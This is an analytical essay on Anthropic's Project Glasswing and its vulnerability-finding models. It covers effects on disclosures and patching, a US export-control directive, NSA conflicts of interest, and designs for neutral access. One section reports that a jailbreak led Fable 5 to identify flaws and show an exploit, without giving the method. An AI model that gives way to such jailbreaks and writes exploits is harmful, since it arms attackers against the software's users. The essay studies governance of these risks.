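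Anthropic also released Fable 5 sooner than its statements suggested. On June 2, it still considered the available safeguards too weak for a general release, but Fable 5 came out within four weeks. One explanation is that Anthropic settled for blocking nearly all dual-use work, which is easier than telling attackers from defenders. This let Anthropic sell the model for everything else, but defenders outside the program still couldn't use it for much of their work.

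### What members found

To measure what the head start achieved, Mosk studied 13 firms with early access, namely the 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. None of these Chinese firms could join, because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. Firms in other countries make a poor comparison after June 2, because some may be among the new members Anthropic did not name.

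Mosk counted the vulnerabilities that each firm published in the six months before and after the launch, then compared the change at member firms with the change at Chinese firms. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as the members' much larger size, as long as the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

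Relative to the Chinese firms, members increased their disclosures by about 120 percent, adding 36 vulnerabilities per firm each month to the previous 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150 percent. Disclosures of vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over a network, without a password or any help from the victim, roughly doubled.

Mosk found that hard-to-confirm flaws increased about as much as those a machine can verify, so the increase was not limited to the flaws easiest for AI to find. A memory error often makes a program crash, so a model can quickly check whether it has found one. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because someone has to know what the software is supposed to allow.

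The timing suggests that members were publishing new finds rather than clearing out old reports. Firms reserve a number in the public CVE catalogue before they publish a flaw, and the median wait between the two steps fell from 75 days to 22. The average member also published more flaws found by its own security team, up from about 4 per month before the launch to 32 after it. This increase is the best evidence that the model itself helped, since those teams were the ones using it.

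Members did not become slower at fixing the flaws we can observe. For flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to them, Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Organizations that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still shipped fixes for members' flaws in a median of one day. But records of published flaws leave out those still waiting for a patch, so these figures could miss a growing backlog.

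### How much of the increase came from Mythos

The comparison depends on the two groups having followed similar trends before the members got access, and Mosk found no significant difference. He also found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, which is reassuring. If China had begun to suppress disclosures in April, the members' gains would have been exaggerated. But Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before.

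A harder problem is that Chinese firms could use neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February and was already good at finding flaws. When Mosk allowed for this, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120 percent to 63 percent.

He also compared members with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. These firms could use the public American models, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos Preview. Members' disclosures rose by about 40 percent relative to this group, though the result is only weakly significant. The comparison had to end in May, so it covers only the first two months, and the increase among members was larger later.

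Oracle's case shows how hard it is to separate the causes of these increases. Oracle was not a launch partner, but its published vulnerabilities rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 a month from June to September. The last figure is higher than any member's, including Google's 671 and Microsoft's 592. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in June or used another developer's model. OpenAI was expanding its own program in the same months. The Linux Foundation had access from the start, but its count rose only from 9 a month to 10.

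Mythos Preview probably helped members find more, but the headline doubling measures the advantage of firms with good American AI models over firms without them. A better estimate of what this one model added is between 40 and 63 percent, and even that range is uncertain because there were only 13 firms.

### What happened to attacks

The share of members' vulnerabilities that attackers were already using when the firm published them fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms and by about 60 percent relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

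The number of flaws attackers were already using did not change, although this sounds like a large drop in attacks. Suppose a group of firms publishes 400 flaws in a month, and attackers are already using four of them, or 1 percent. If the firms then publish 1,000 flaws and attackers are still using four, the share falls to 0.4 percent, even though nobody has suffered fewer attacks.

Mosk draws the same conclusion and calls the fall in the share suggestive. His results do show that the extra disclosures caused no obvious wave of attacks, which was a real danger because public exploit code for members' flaws rose by about two thirds. But attacks are so rare that his data can only rule out a doubling, and he could have missed a moderate rise or fall.

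A benefit may still appear later, because most of the exploits attackers used between April and September probably predate Glasswing. If members removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found in 2027, the number of attacks should start to fall then. If the number stays flat, that would suggest members and attackers were mostly finding different flaws.

### Where the outside researchers went

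Many independent researchers earn bug bounties by searching big companies' software, and Glasswing gave those companies a tool that the researchers couldn't use. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw published in 2024. Those who had worked only on members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and were no more likely to stop working.

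The 57 percent drop is from a small base, because most researchers get credit for a flaw only occasionally. For the 981 who had done more than half their work on members' code, the drop comes to about one flaw every two years. Their reports on that code had already been falling gradually in 2025, so Glasswing may not explain all of the decline.

Meanwhile, the total number of flaws that outsiders reported to members roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. So established researchers seem to have moved away from members' software while newcomers started working on it, perhaps with the help of public AI models. Mosk has no data on what either group earned.

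The researchers' move could help companies that Anthropic left out, because experienced people were now searching those companies' code instead. It would not help them much if the researchers sold what they found to an exploit broker. Mosk's data cover only published flaws, so they can't show how often that happened, if at all.

### From finding flaws to installing patches

Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by October. The 13 firms in Mosk's study published only about 470 extra vulnerabilities a month. At that rate, publishing the first 10,000 would take about 21 months. Members can fix some flaws without publishing them, so the backlog of unfixed flaws may be smaller, but outsiders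 cannot measure it.

Open-source software gives a clearer view, because Anthropic searches it directly and publishes a count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
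| Listed as disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Listed as fixed | 217 |

The security vendor VulnCheck took these numbers as evidence of failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck could find only 442 published vulnerabilities crediting Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and attackers had used two of them.

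Part of this criticism is unfair. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the 217 fixes should be compared with the 5,087 disclosed flaws, not the 37,966 possible ones. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the count leaves out flaws that members such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software, which is where Mosk found most of the benefit.

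The count of fixes also seems to be out of date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic had not updated its list from May until early September. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic had confirmed patches by the end of November for 629 of the 5,087 flaws, which were spread across 680 open-source projects. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed about 4 to 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which is low, as VulnCheck rightly says.

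Anthropic had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of these may have been minor, and a company can change its own systems without asking anyone. But the contrast with 629 fits the other evidence that organizations with staff and control over their code can act on a large number of findings, which volunteers often can't do.

Human review was the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. In response, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers get reports faster but now have to check them themselves.

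The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl had published 34 of their OSS Scanner reports by early November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic's 94 percent accuracy rate therefore doesn't apply to OSS Scanner. That rate covers only findings that reviewers had checked, and they may have picked the most promising ones.

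The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, received more accurate reports but had more of them to handle. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a single email containing 372 detailed reports, none of them false positives. One person maintains the project as a hobby, and its rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. The maintainer had already fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak found earlier in the year, so Anthropic's model added many new findings.

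In Landolt and colleagues' game, the ideal head start doubled when defenders had two flaws to fix instead of one. A lone maintainer with 372 flaws to fix would need either more people to help or a head start far longer than any developer is likely to give.

Flaws are also staying secret for less time. VulnCheck counted two duplicates on Anthropic's list in September and more than 1,600 in November, and attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while the reports were pending. Some duplicates could also come from the model reporting the same flaw twice. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that independent discovery is becoming more common. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws before it publishes them and 45 days for others, down from 90 days for both. Anthropic had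 already left some serious flaws unpublished past the 90-day limit.

Shorter deadlines put pressure on software makers, but they don't make users install patches any faster. Anthropic will now publish the technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45. If users install patches at the steady rate Landolt and colleagues assume, 48 percent will have installed a patch when the details are published, compared with 71 percent under the old rule. Nobody has published figures on how many users have installed the patches from Glasswing, so we don't know how much safer Glasswing has made computers in everyday use.

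### Defenders without access

The head start helped members find more flaws, with no visible slowdown in fixing them. Its effect on everyone else is less clear, because Mosk's study measures the difference between members and other firms, and that difference would grow even if other firms were as safe as before.

The race described earlier suggests that a company Anthropic turned away could be safer than if everyone had received Mythos Preview, for as long as its attackers also lack the model. During that time the attackers are 1.5 weeks ahead, compared with 3.1 weeks after a public release. The company would also benefit from members' patches to software it uses.

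This changes if attackers get a comparable model while the company is still waiting. They would then need 7.1 weeks to write an exploit, while the company would need 13.2 weeks to release a patch, leaving it more than six weeks behind. To avoid this, a developer should widen access before open models catch up. Anthropic opened its three-tier program in October, in the middle of the period when, by AISI's estimate, open models would catch up. Companies could already get more limited help from Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which had been running on it since August. This access may have come in time for some defenders, but the margin was small.

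We can't infer from any of this why Anthropic chose its dates, because members would have found the same flaws whether Anthropic kept the group small for safety, for lack of computing power, or to make access more valuable. Its internal discussions before October would be better evidence. We would expect them to cover test results and patching backlogs if Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards or for members to finish patching, and lost customers if it was mainly responding to OpenAI.

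## Governments as gatekeepers and customers

A government could decide who gets a dangerous model instead of leaving the choice to the developer. It has no security product to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to favor a large customer or delay a competitor's scanner, and it knows things about attackers that companies don't. But governments also break into networks, so the officials who decide who may use a flaw-finding model may have colleagues who want some of those flaws left unpatched. The United States began testing parts of this arrangement in June 2026.

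### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

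In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that it knew of no earlier case in which the US had applied export controls to a particular AI model. These controls also cover foreigners inside the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw.

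Anthropic confirms that the directive followed the Amazon researchers' report, but the account of how the White House learned of the weakness comes from anonymous sources. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon, who said that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. A source also told Reuters that Jassy was among several tech leaders who had raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

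Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models through its cloud service and belonged to Glasswing. All three gave Amazon a reason to want the models on sale, so it probably wasn't trying to hurt Anthropic. It had also reported the weakness to Anthropic, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models. Still, the government acted one day after hearing about the weakness from a company with a large financial stake in the outcome.

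### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor, simple and already known. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts."

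Anthropic later tested at least eight less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and each could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown did little to hold back attackers.

Anthropic had been telling officials for two months that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, which helps explain the officials' reaction. An official who believed this and then heard about a hole in the safeguards had good reason to act before studying the details. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable 5 to return "as soon as possible."

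Export controls were a strange choice, however, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order also barred British and Canadian researchers at Anthropic from their own work. The government may have used export controls because no law gave it a more suitable power.

The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks failed over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. There is no evidence that the June directive was retaliation. But a government that decides whether a company may sell its product can use that power as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and a company that fears this may give way without being threatened.

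### The terms of return

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners." The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what had changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also promised to:

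- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests

Government testers need computing power, and an agency that had to pay for it might test less. But if the company being tested provided it for free, the testers would be relying on that company.

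The order had been about foreign users, but none of the published changes concerned nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had satisfied officials on that point. Other developers therefore learned that the government might shut down a model, but not how to avoid that.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The June weakness would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. Such a scale would give officials a better basis for action than a phone call, but the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to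 judge.

### Defenders abroad

Ten days before the directive, Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Access to Mythos 5 began to return on June 26, starting with US organizations. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for international partners. The next day, it announced that access to both models was back but did not say whether every foreign partner had it.

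The interruption therefore lasted 14 days for the approved American organizations and at least 19 for foreign ones. A defender who stopped work for 19 days would lose more than the 1.5-week lead that exclusive access gave defenders in Landolt and colleagues' model. Most defenders probably lost much less, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

The lasting damage may be to trust. A hospital or power company abroad now has to plan for the possibility that a decision in Washington will take away its best security tool overnight. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that leaders at the G7 summit that month talked a lot about "tech sovereignty," meaning less reliance on American companies, though they knew they couldn't ignore the best models.

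Foreign defenders may be worse off with the US government as gatekeeper than with a developer. The developer wants to sell to them, while American intelligence agencies may want to get into some of their networks.

### Approving customers one by one

OpenAI faced a milder version of this in the same month, when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance.

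Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies got the GPT-5.6 preview on June 26, all with government approval. OpenAI's announcement used milder language, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But according to The Information, Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer."

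The administration lifted the limits in early July. A White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light," saying the company had never needed permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That seems legally correct. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the same government had forced OpenAI's main rival to shut down two models, so refusing would have been a large risk.

Officials now also have a regular say in who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access.

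### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the directive against Anthropic. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking skills:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests.
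2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

The order also led to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has found, as Inside Privacy describes.

The order rules out using this process as a mandatory license. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that companies could still come to feel they have to follow it. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that this had begun before the process was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the opposite weakness, that a developer could decline to take part.

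The administration finished the detailed framework in August but decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)), and most of what we know about it comes from leaks. It exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026)), including some of the models attackers can use most freely. It also contains no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, as happened at Hugging Face (Axios' September *Scoop* (2026)).

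There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, because they may describe attack methods, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't learn who those partners are. One nonprofit, quoted by Nolan (2026) in Fortune, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Outsiders therefore can't check the choice of customers any better than they could when Anthropic made it alone.

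Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, the public lost an independent check on developers' claims just as an intelligence agency took over the main decision about which models were dangerous.

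### What the MONITOR Act would change

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The bill had not become law by early December.

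The bill would give Anthropic something close to the legal process it asked for in June. It would put a civilian department in charge, while the executive order relies on the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned."

The Commerce Department does not run spying operations, but part of its job is to promote American business. When Lutnick announced that his office had approved Fable 5, he said one aim was to strengthen "America's leadership in AI". A regulator with that aim might be too lenient with American developers, much as a developer might be with itself. If approval covers only releases, developers would still choose which customers get gated access.

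### Intelligence agencies and the military as customers

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI in national security. It later reached agreements with seven leading AI companies, according to The Straits Times. By June 2026, it was looking to replace Anthropic. A presidential memorandum that month directed the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

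We know much less about whether these agencies may use the models to attack. Pentagon officials tend to talk publicly about defense. Katherine Sutton, who oversees cyber policy there, saw "huge opportunity" in models like Mythos for writing secure code, according to GovCon Wire's *Pentagon Leader Sees 'Opportunity' in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos* (2026).

In Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a blog's copy of a news story, an unnamed US official said that one aim of early access was for the intelligence community to "study and exploit" the tools before Russia and China knew what the tools could do. This is weak evidence, and "exploit" may just mean "make use of." But an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks would very likely be interested in the best tool for doing so.

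The access programs' public rules would not allow a spy agency to hack a target, since they require authorization to test someone else's system and the agency would not have it. A separate government contract could have different terms, but any terms on offensive hacking are not public. A developer could say publicly whether it permits such use without revealing any operation.

The 30-day window in the executive order could be valuable to government hackers. At the weekly success rates that Landolt and colleagues' simulated experts gave for Mythos Preview, an agency would have about a 32 percent chance of finding a particular flaw and writing an exploit for it within four weeks. If it went after 100 flaws, it could have about 32 exploits before any outside defender had the model. These rates are guesses. The order does provide for limits on how the government uses a model during the window,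 but we can't tell whether they forbid offensive use because the framework is secret.

Giving the NSA control over access decisions would replace the seller's interest in sales with the agency's interest in carrying out attacks. An agency that wanted new models early could set a low threshold for which models the rules cover. It could also prefer a short list of trusted partners, since every defender who gets the model may fix a flaw the agency was using.

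### The NSA's two missions

The NSA has faced this conflict of interest for decades. It collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and also protects the government's most sensitive systems.

In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, a review group appointed by President Obama advised moving the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. The group saw a conflict of interest, because NSA staff who find a way to break into a system may not want the flaw patched. It also thought companies would be more willing to trust a purely defensive agency.

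In February 2016, the NSA announced that it would merge its spying and defensive directorates into one operations directorate. Its director, Michael Rogers, argued that both sides did much the same technical work and would do it better together. An agency that knows how to break into a system does know how to protect it, and AI developers make a similar point about their models. But the merger gave outsiders no new way to check whether spying or defense took priority when the two conflicted.

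The record since then is mixed. The NSA created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, and a few months later it told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw and publicly took credit. The agency can clearly put defense first at times, but we can't judge from one disclosure how often it does.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government does have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it, known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests of different agencies. The White House published the current rules in November 2017:

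1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
4. If agencies disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a solution.
5. If they fail, a review board from about ten departments and agencies decides by consensus or majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
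6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The agencies weigh how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is for spying or law enforcement. The board includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which have many reasons to want a flaw fixed and little use for keeping it secret.

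In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. The flaws it kept could include all of the most useful ones. Officials also told Reuters that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. For the 2023 fiscal year, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, including ten that it had kept in earlier years. It did not publish how many it still held, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed.

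Critics also object to the exceptions. Agencies can keep a flaw out of the normal process if an agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller forbids disclosure, so a seller who wants a flaw to stay secret can write that into the contract. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders to open a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The process also rests mostly on presidential policy, which a president can change.

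The best-known failure is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. At the yearly rate RAND found, there is about a 25 percent chance that somebody else will disclose a flaw within five years, not counting the added risk of theft.

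### Applying the process to AI

The rules cover flaws, not the models that find them, so an agency that finds a flaw using Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber should submit it like any other. The executive order provides for nondisclosure terms when the government gets early access to a model. These terms appear meant to protect the developer's secrets, but the unpublished framework could extend them to the flaws themselves, which would create another exception to the rules.

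The larger problem is volume. A procedure that discusses each disputed case separately and led to 39 disclosures in a year could not handle even 1 percent of the 129,000 flaws Glasswing had verified by October. An agency with a backlog would in effect be withholding every flaw it had not yet decided on.

CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University, argues that the U.S. government should lead on defense because companies mainly want to limit their liability and bad publicity. The researchers also note that the government has cut the budget of CISA, its civilian cyber defense agency. With fewer defenders, the government has fewer people to argue for disclosing vulnerabilities and to help patch them.

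When an agency finds a flaw with a commercial model, other users of the same model are likely to find it too. Officials could therefore shorten the queue by having agencies report such flaws automatically, unless an agency convinces the board to make an exception.

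## Neutral access and public-interest tiers

Developers and governments can both have a conflict of interest in deciding who gets a model, because developers have products to sell and governments may want some flaws left open. Under neutral access, someone with no sales interest would use published rules to decide who qualifies. Defenders who qualify but cannot pay would still be left out, so those whose security matters to others need a public-interest tier that offers free or subsidized access.

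When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it wrote that "an independent, third-party body" might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. It did not offer to give up its choice of customers, and in December it was still choosing them, with the US government involved only at the top tier.

### How an independent gatekeeper would work

An independent body could take applications for the gated models of every participating developer. It would need six rules:

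1. It publishes the criteria for each access tier.
2. It decides by a fixed deadline.
3. It gives a refused applicant written reasons that name the unmet criterion.
4. It lets applicants appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.
5. The developer can veto an approved applicant only for safety reasons. It has to log each reason, and an outside reviewer checks it.
6. It regularly publishes the numbers of refusals, delays and vetoes, and shows separately how applicants that compete with the developer fared.

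The developer needs a veto because it may know things the body doesn't, such as that an applicant's account was used in an attempted attack the week before. It would also need the power to cut off a misbehaving customer at once and explain afterwards.

This design addresses the conflict of interest over who gets access. It does much less to address the conflict over judging danger, because the developer would still decide which models need gated access and could bypass the body by declaring a model safe enough for everyone.

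### One applicant, step by step

Suppose a company with 40 employees makes medication-record software for 60 small hospitals. Its programmers have found a possible way around the login. They want a model to write an exploit to confirm that the flaw is serious before they ask the hospitals to install an emergency update.

Under Anthropic's current rules, the company could probably get Defense Access within days. It would have to attest that its staff log in with two-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys every seven days. But writing the exploit requires Red Team Access.

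An in-house team applying for that higher tier must name its lead and prove the organization has a security program, for instance with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also needs certified testers, public work or a redacted test report. A company with 40 employees may have none of these. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so the company would have to hire a firm that already has access or wait for a firm to get it.

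These requirements are reasonable, since a careless company with an exploit-writing model endangers its own customers. But the company cannot find out whether Anthropic would have been more flexible with a large customer.

With a neutral body, the same application might go like this:

- **Day 1.** The company sends the body one application, which covers both Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **Day 5.** The body has confirmed the company's identity and its rights to the code, and has called two of the hospitals.
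- **Day 10.** The company fails the criterion on having a testing team. The published rules allow a narrower grant in such cases, so three named employees may develop exploits for 90 days, only for the company's own code and only on an isolated test system.
- **Day 12.** Anthropic vetoes one of the three because somebody used that employee's account in an earlier break-in. It logs the reason.
- **Day 15.** The company names a different employee, and work begins.

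Fifteen days is no faster than Anthropic's own two-week target, but the company can see which criterion it failed, appeal, and switch developers without starting again. If the company also sold a code scanner that competed with Claude Security, and Anthropic had logged only "elevated risk" as its reason for the veto, the reviewer would see both facts and could overturn it.

### What it would cost and how it could fail

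If a full review takes ten hours at $100 an hour, reviewing 10,000 applications a year would cost $10 million, a tenth of the credits Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools. Full reviews of 300,000 applications would cost $300 million, so the body would have to automate most reviews in the lowest tier.

Application fees would fall hardest on companies like the hospital supplier. A levy on the developers' sales of gated models would work better, provided the rate is fixed in advance so that no developer can cut the body's budget after a decision it dislikes.

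A neutral body that decides who gets access would probably be too cautious. If it admits an attacker, many people will hear about it, but few will notice if it wrongly turns away a small supplier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and a stricter rule catches nine of them instead of eight but also refuses another 5 percent of honest applicants. The rule then shuts out about 500 defenders to stop one more attacker. That could be worth it for a model that can take over power grids, but is harder to justify for one that helps check reported flaws. Publishing refusal rates would at least let people see how many applicants the body turns away.

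Large companies could also take over the body, much as security vendors outnumbered testers in the standards group that NSS Labs sued. Hospitals, independent researchers and open-source maintainers would need enough seats to prevent this. If several developers accept the same approval, an attacker who fools the body once gets access to all of their models.

The most basic weakness is that a developer could leave a voluntary scheme after a few unwelcome decisions. Only a law could prevent that, and legislators would have to define which models it covers.

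### Weaker and stronger versions

| Measure | Conflict it reduces | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms for rivals | Favoring the developer's own security products | Some of the developer's products launch later | Rivals get the same model but can't match the price |
| Wall between vetting and sales staff | Favoring large customers | Small, mostly staff time | Reviewers recognize big names, and both teams have the same boss |
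| Outside audit | Any bias that shows up in the records | Auditors' fees and access to confidential files | It finds the problem after the harm |
| Neutral access | Choosing customers for commercial reasons | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year | The body is slow, overcautious or captured |
| Full separation of the businesses | Profiting from security products while supplying their competitors | Defenders may get new products later | The developer still sells the model itself |

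Equal terms would need a rule about prices. Suppose a Claude Security scan uses $1,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic adds no fee for scans, so its customer pays $1,000. A rival vendor pays Anthropic the same $1,000 and must also pay its own engineers, so it has to charge perhaps $1,200 for a similar scan. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To make the terms equal in practice, Anthropic would have to offer vendors a wholesale discount or charge separately for its own scanner.

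Separating the staff who review access applications from the sales team is the cheapest measure, and a developer could do it within weeks. Reviewers would not see how much an applicant spends, and salespeople could not contact them about a pending case. Vendors have to describe their products to get approval, so the developer should also keep applicants' product plans from the staff who build Claude Security.

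Under full separation, another company would own the scanners and buy the model on the same terms as everyone else, so the developer would no longer gain by supplying other vendors late. But it would still profit from a growing threat by selling gated access to frightened customers. Separation could also slow useful products, since Claude Security brought customers Mythos scans well before the October tiers. Equal terms and an internal wall are worth trying first, because there is no evidence that any vendor has failed because of a delay.

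### Gold Eagle, Akrites and Athena

Three projects that started in the summer of 2026 look somewhat like neutral institutions. They collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates and get fixes made. They show who is willing to pay for shared defense and what people object to, but none of them decides who may use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

**Gold Eagle** is the federal clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created. The White House (2026) describes it as a joint effort of the Treasury, the cyber defense agency CISA and the Department of War, using "existing authorities and resources." According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Treasury oversees it, and reports arrive through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT/CC center has coordinated disclosures for decades.

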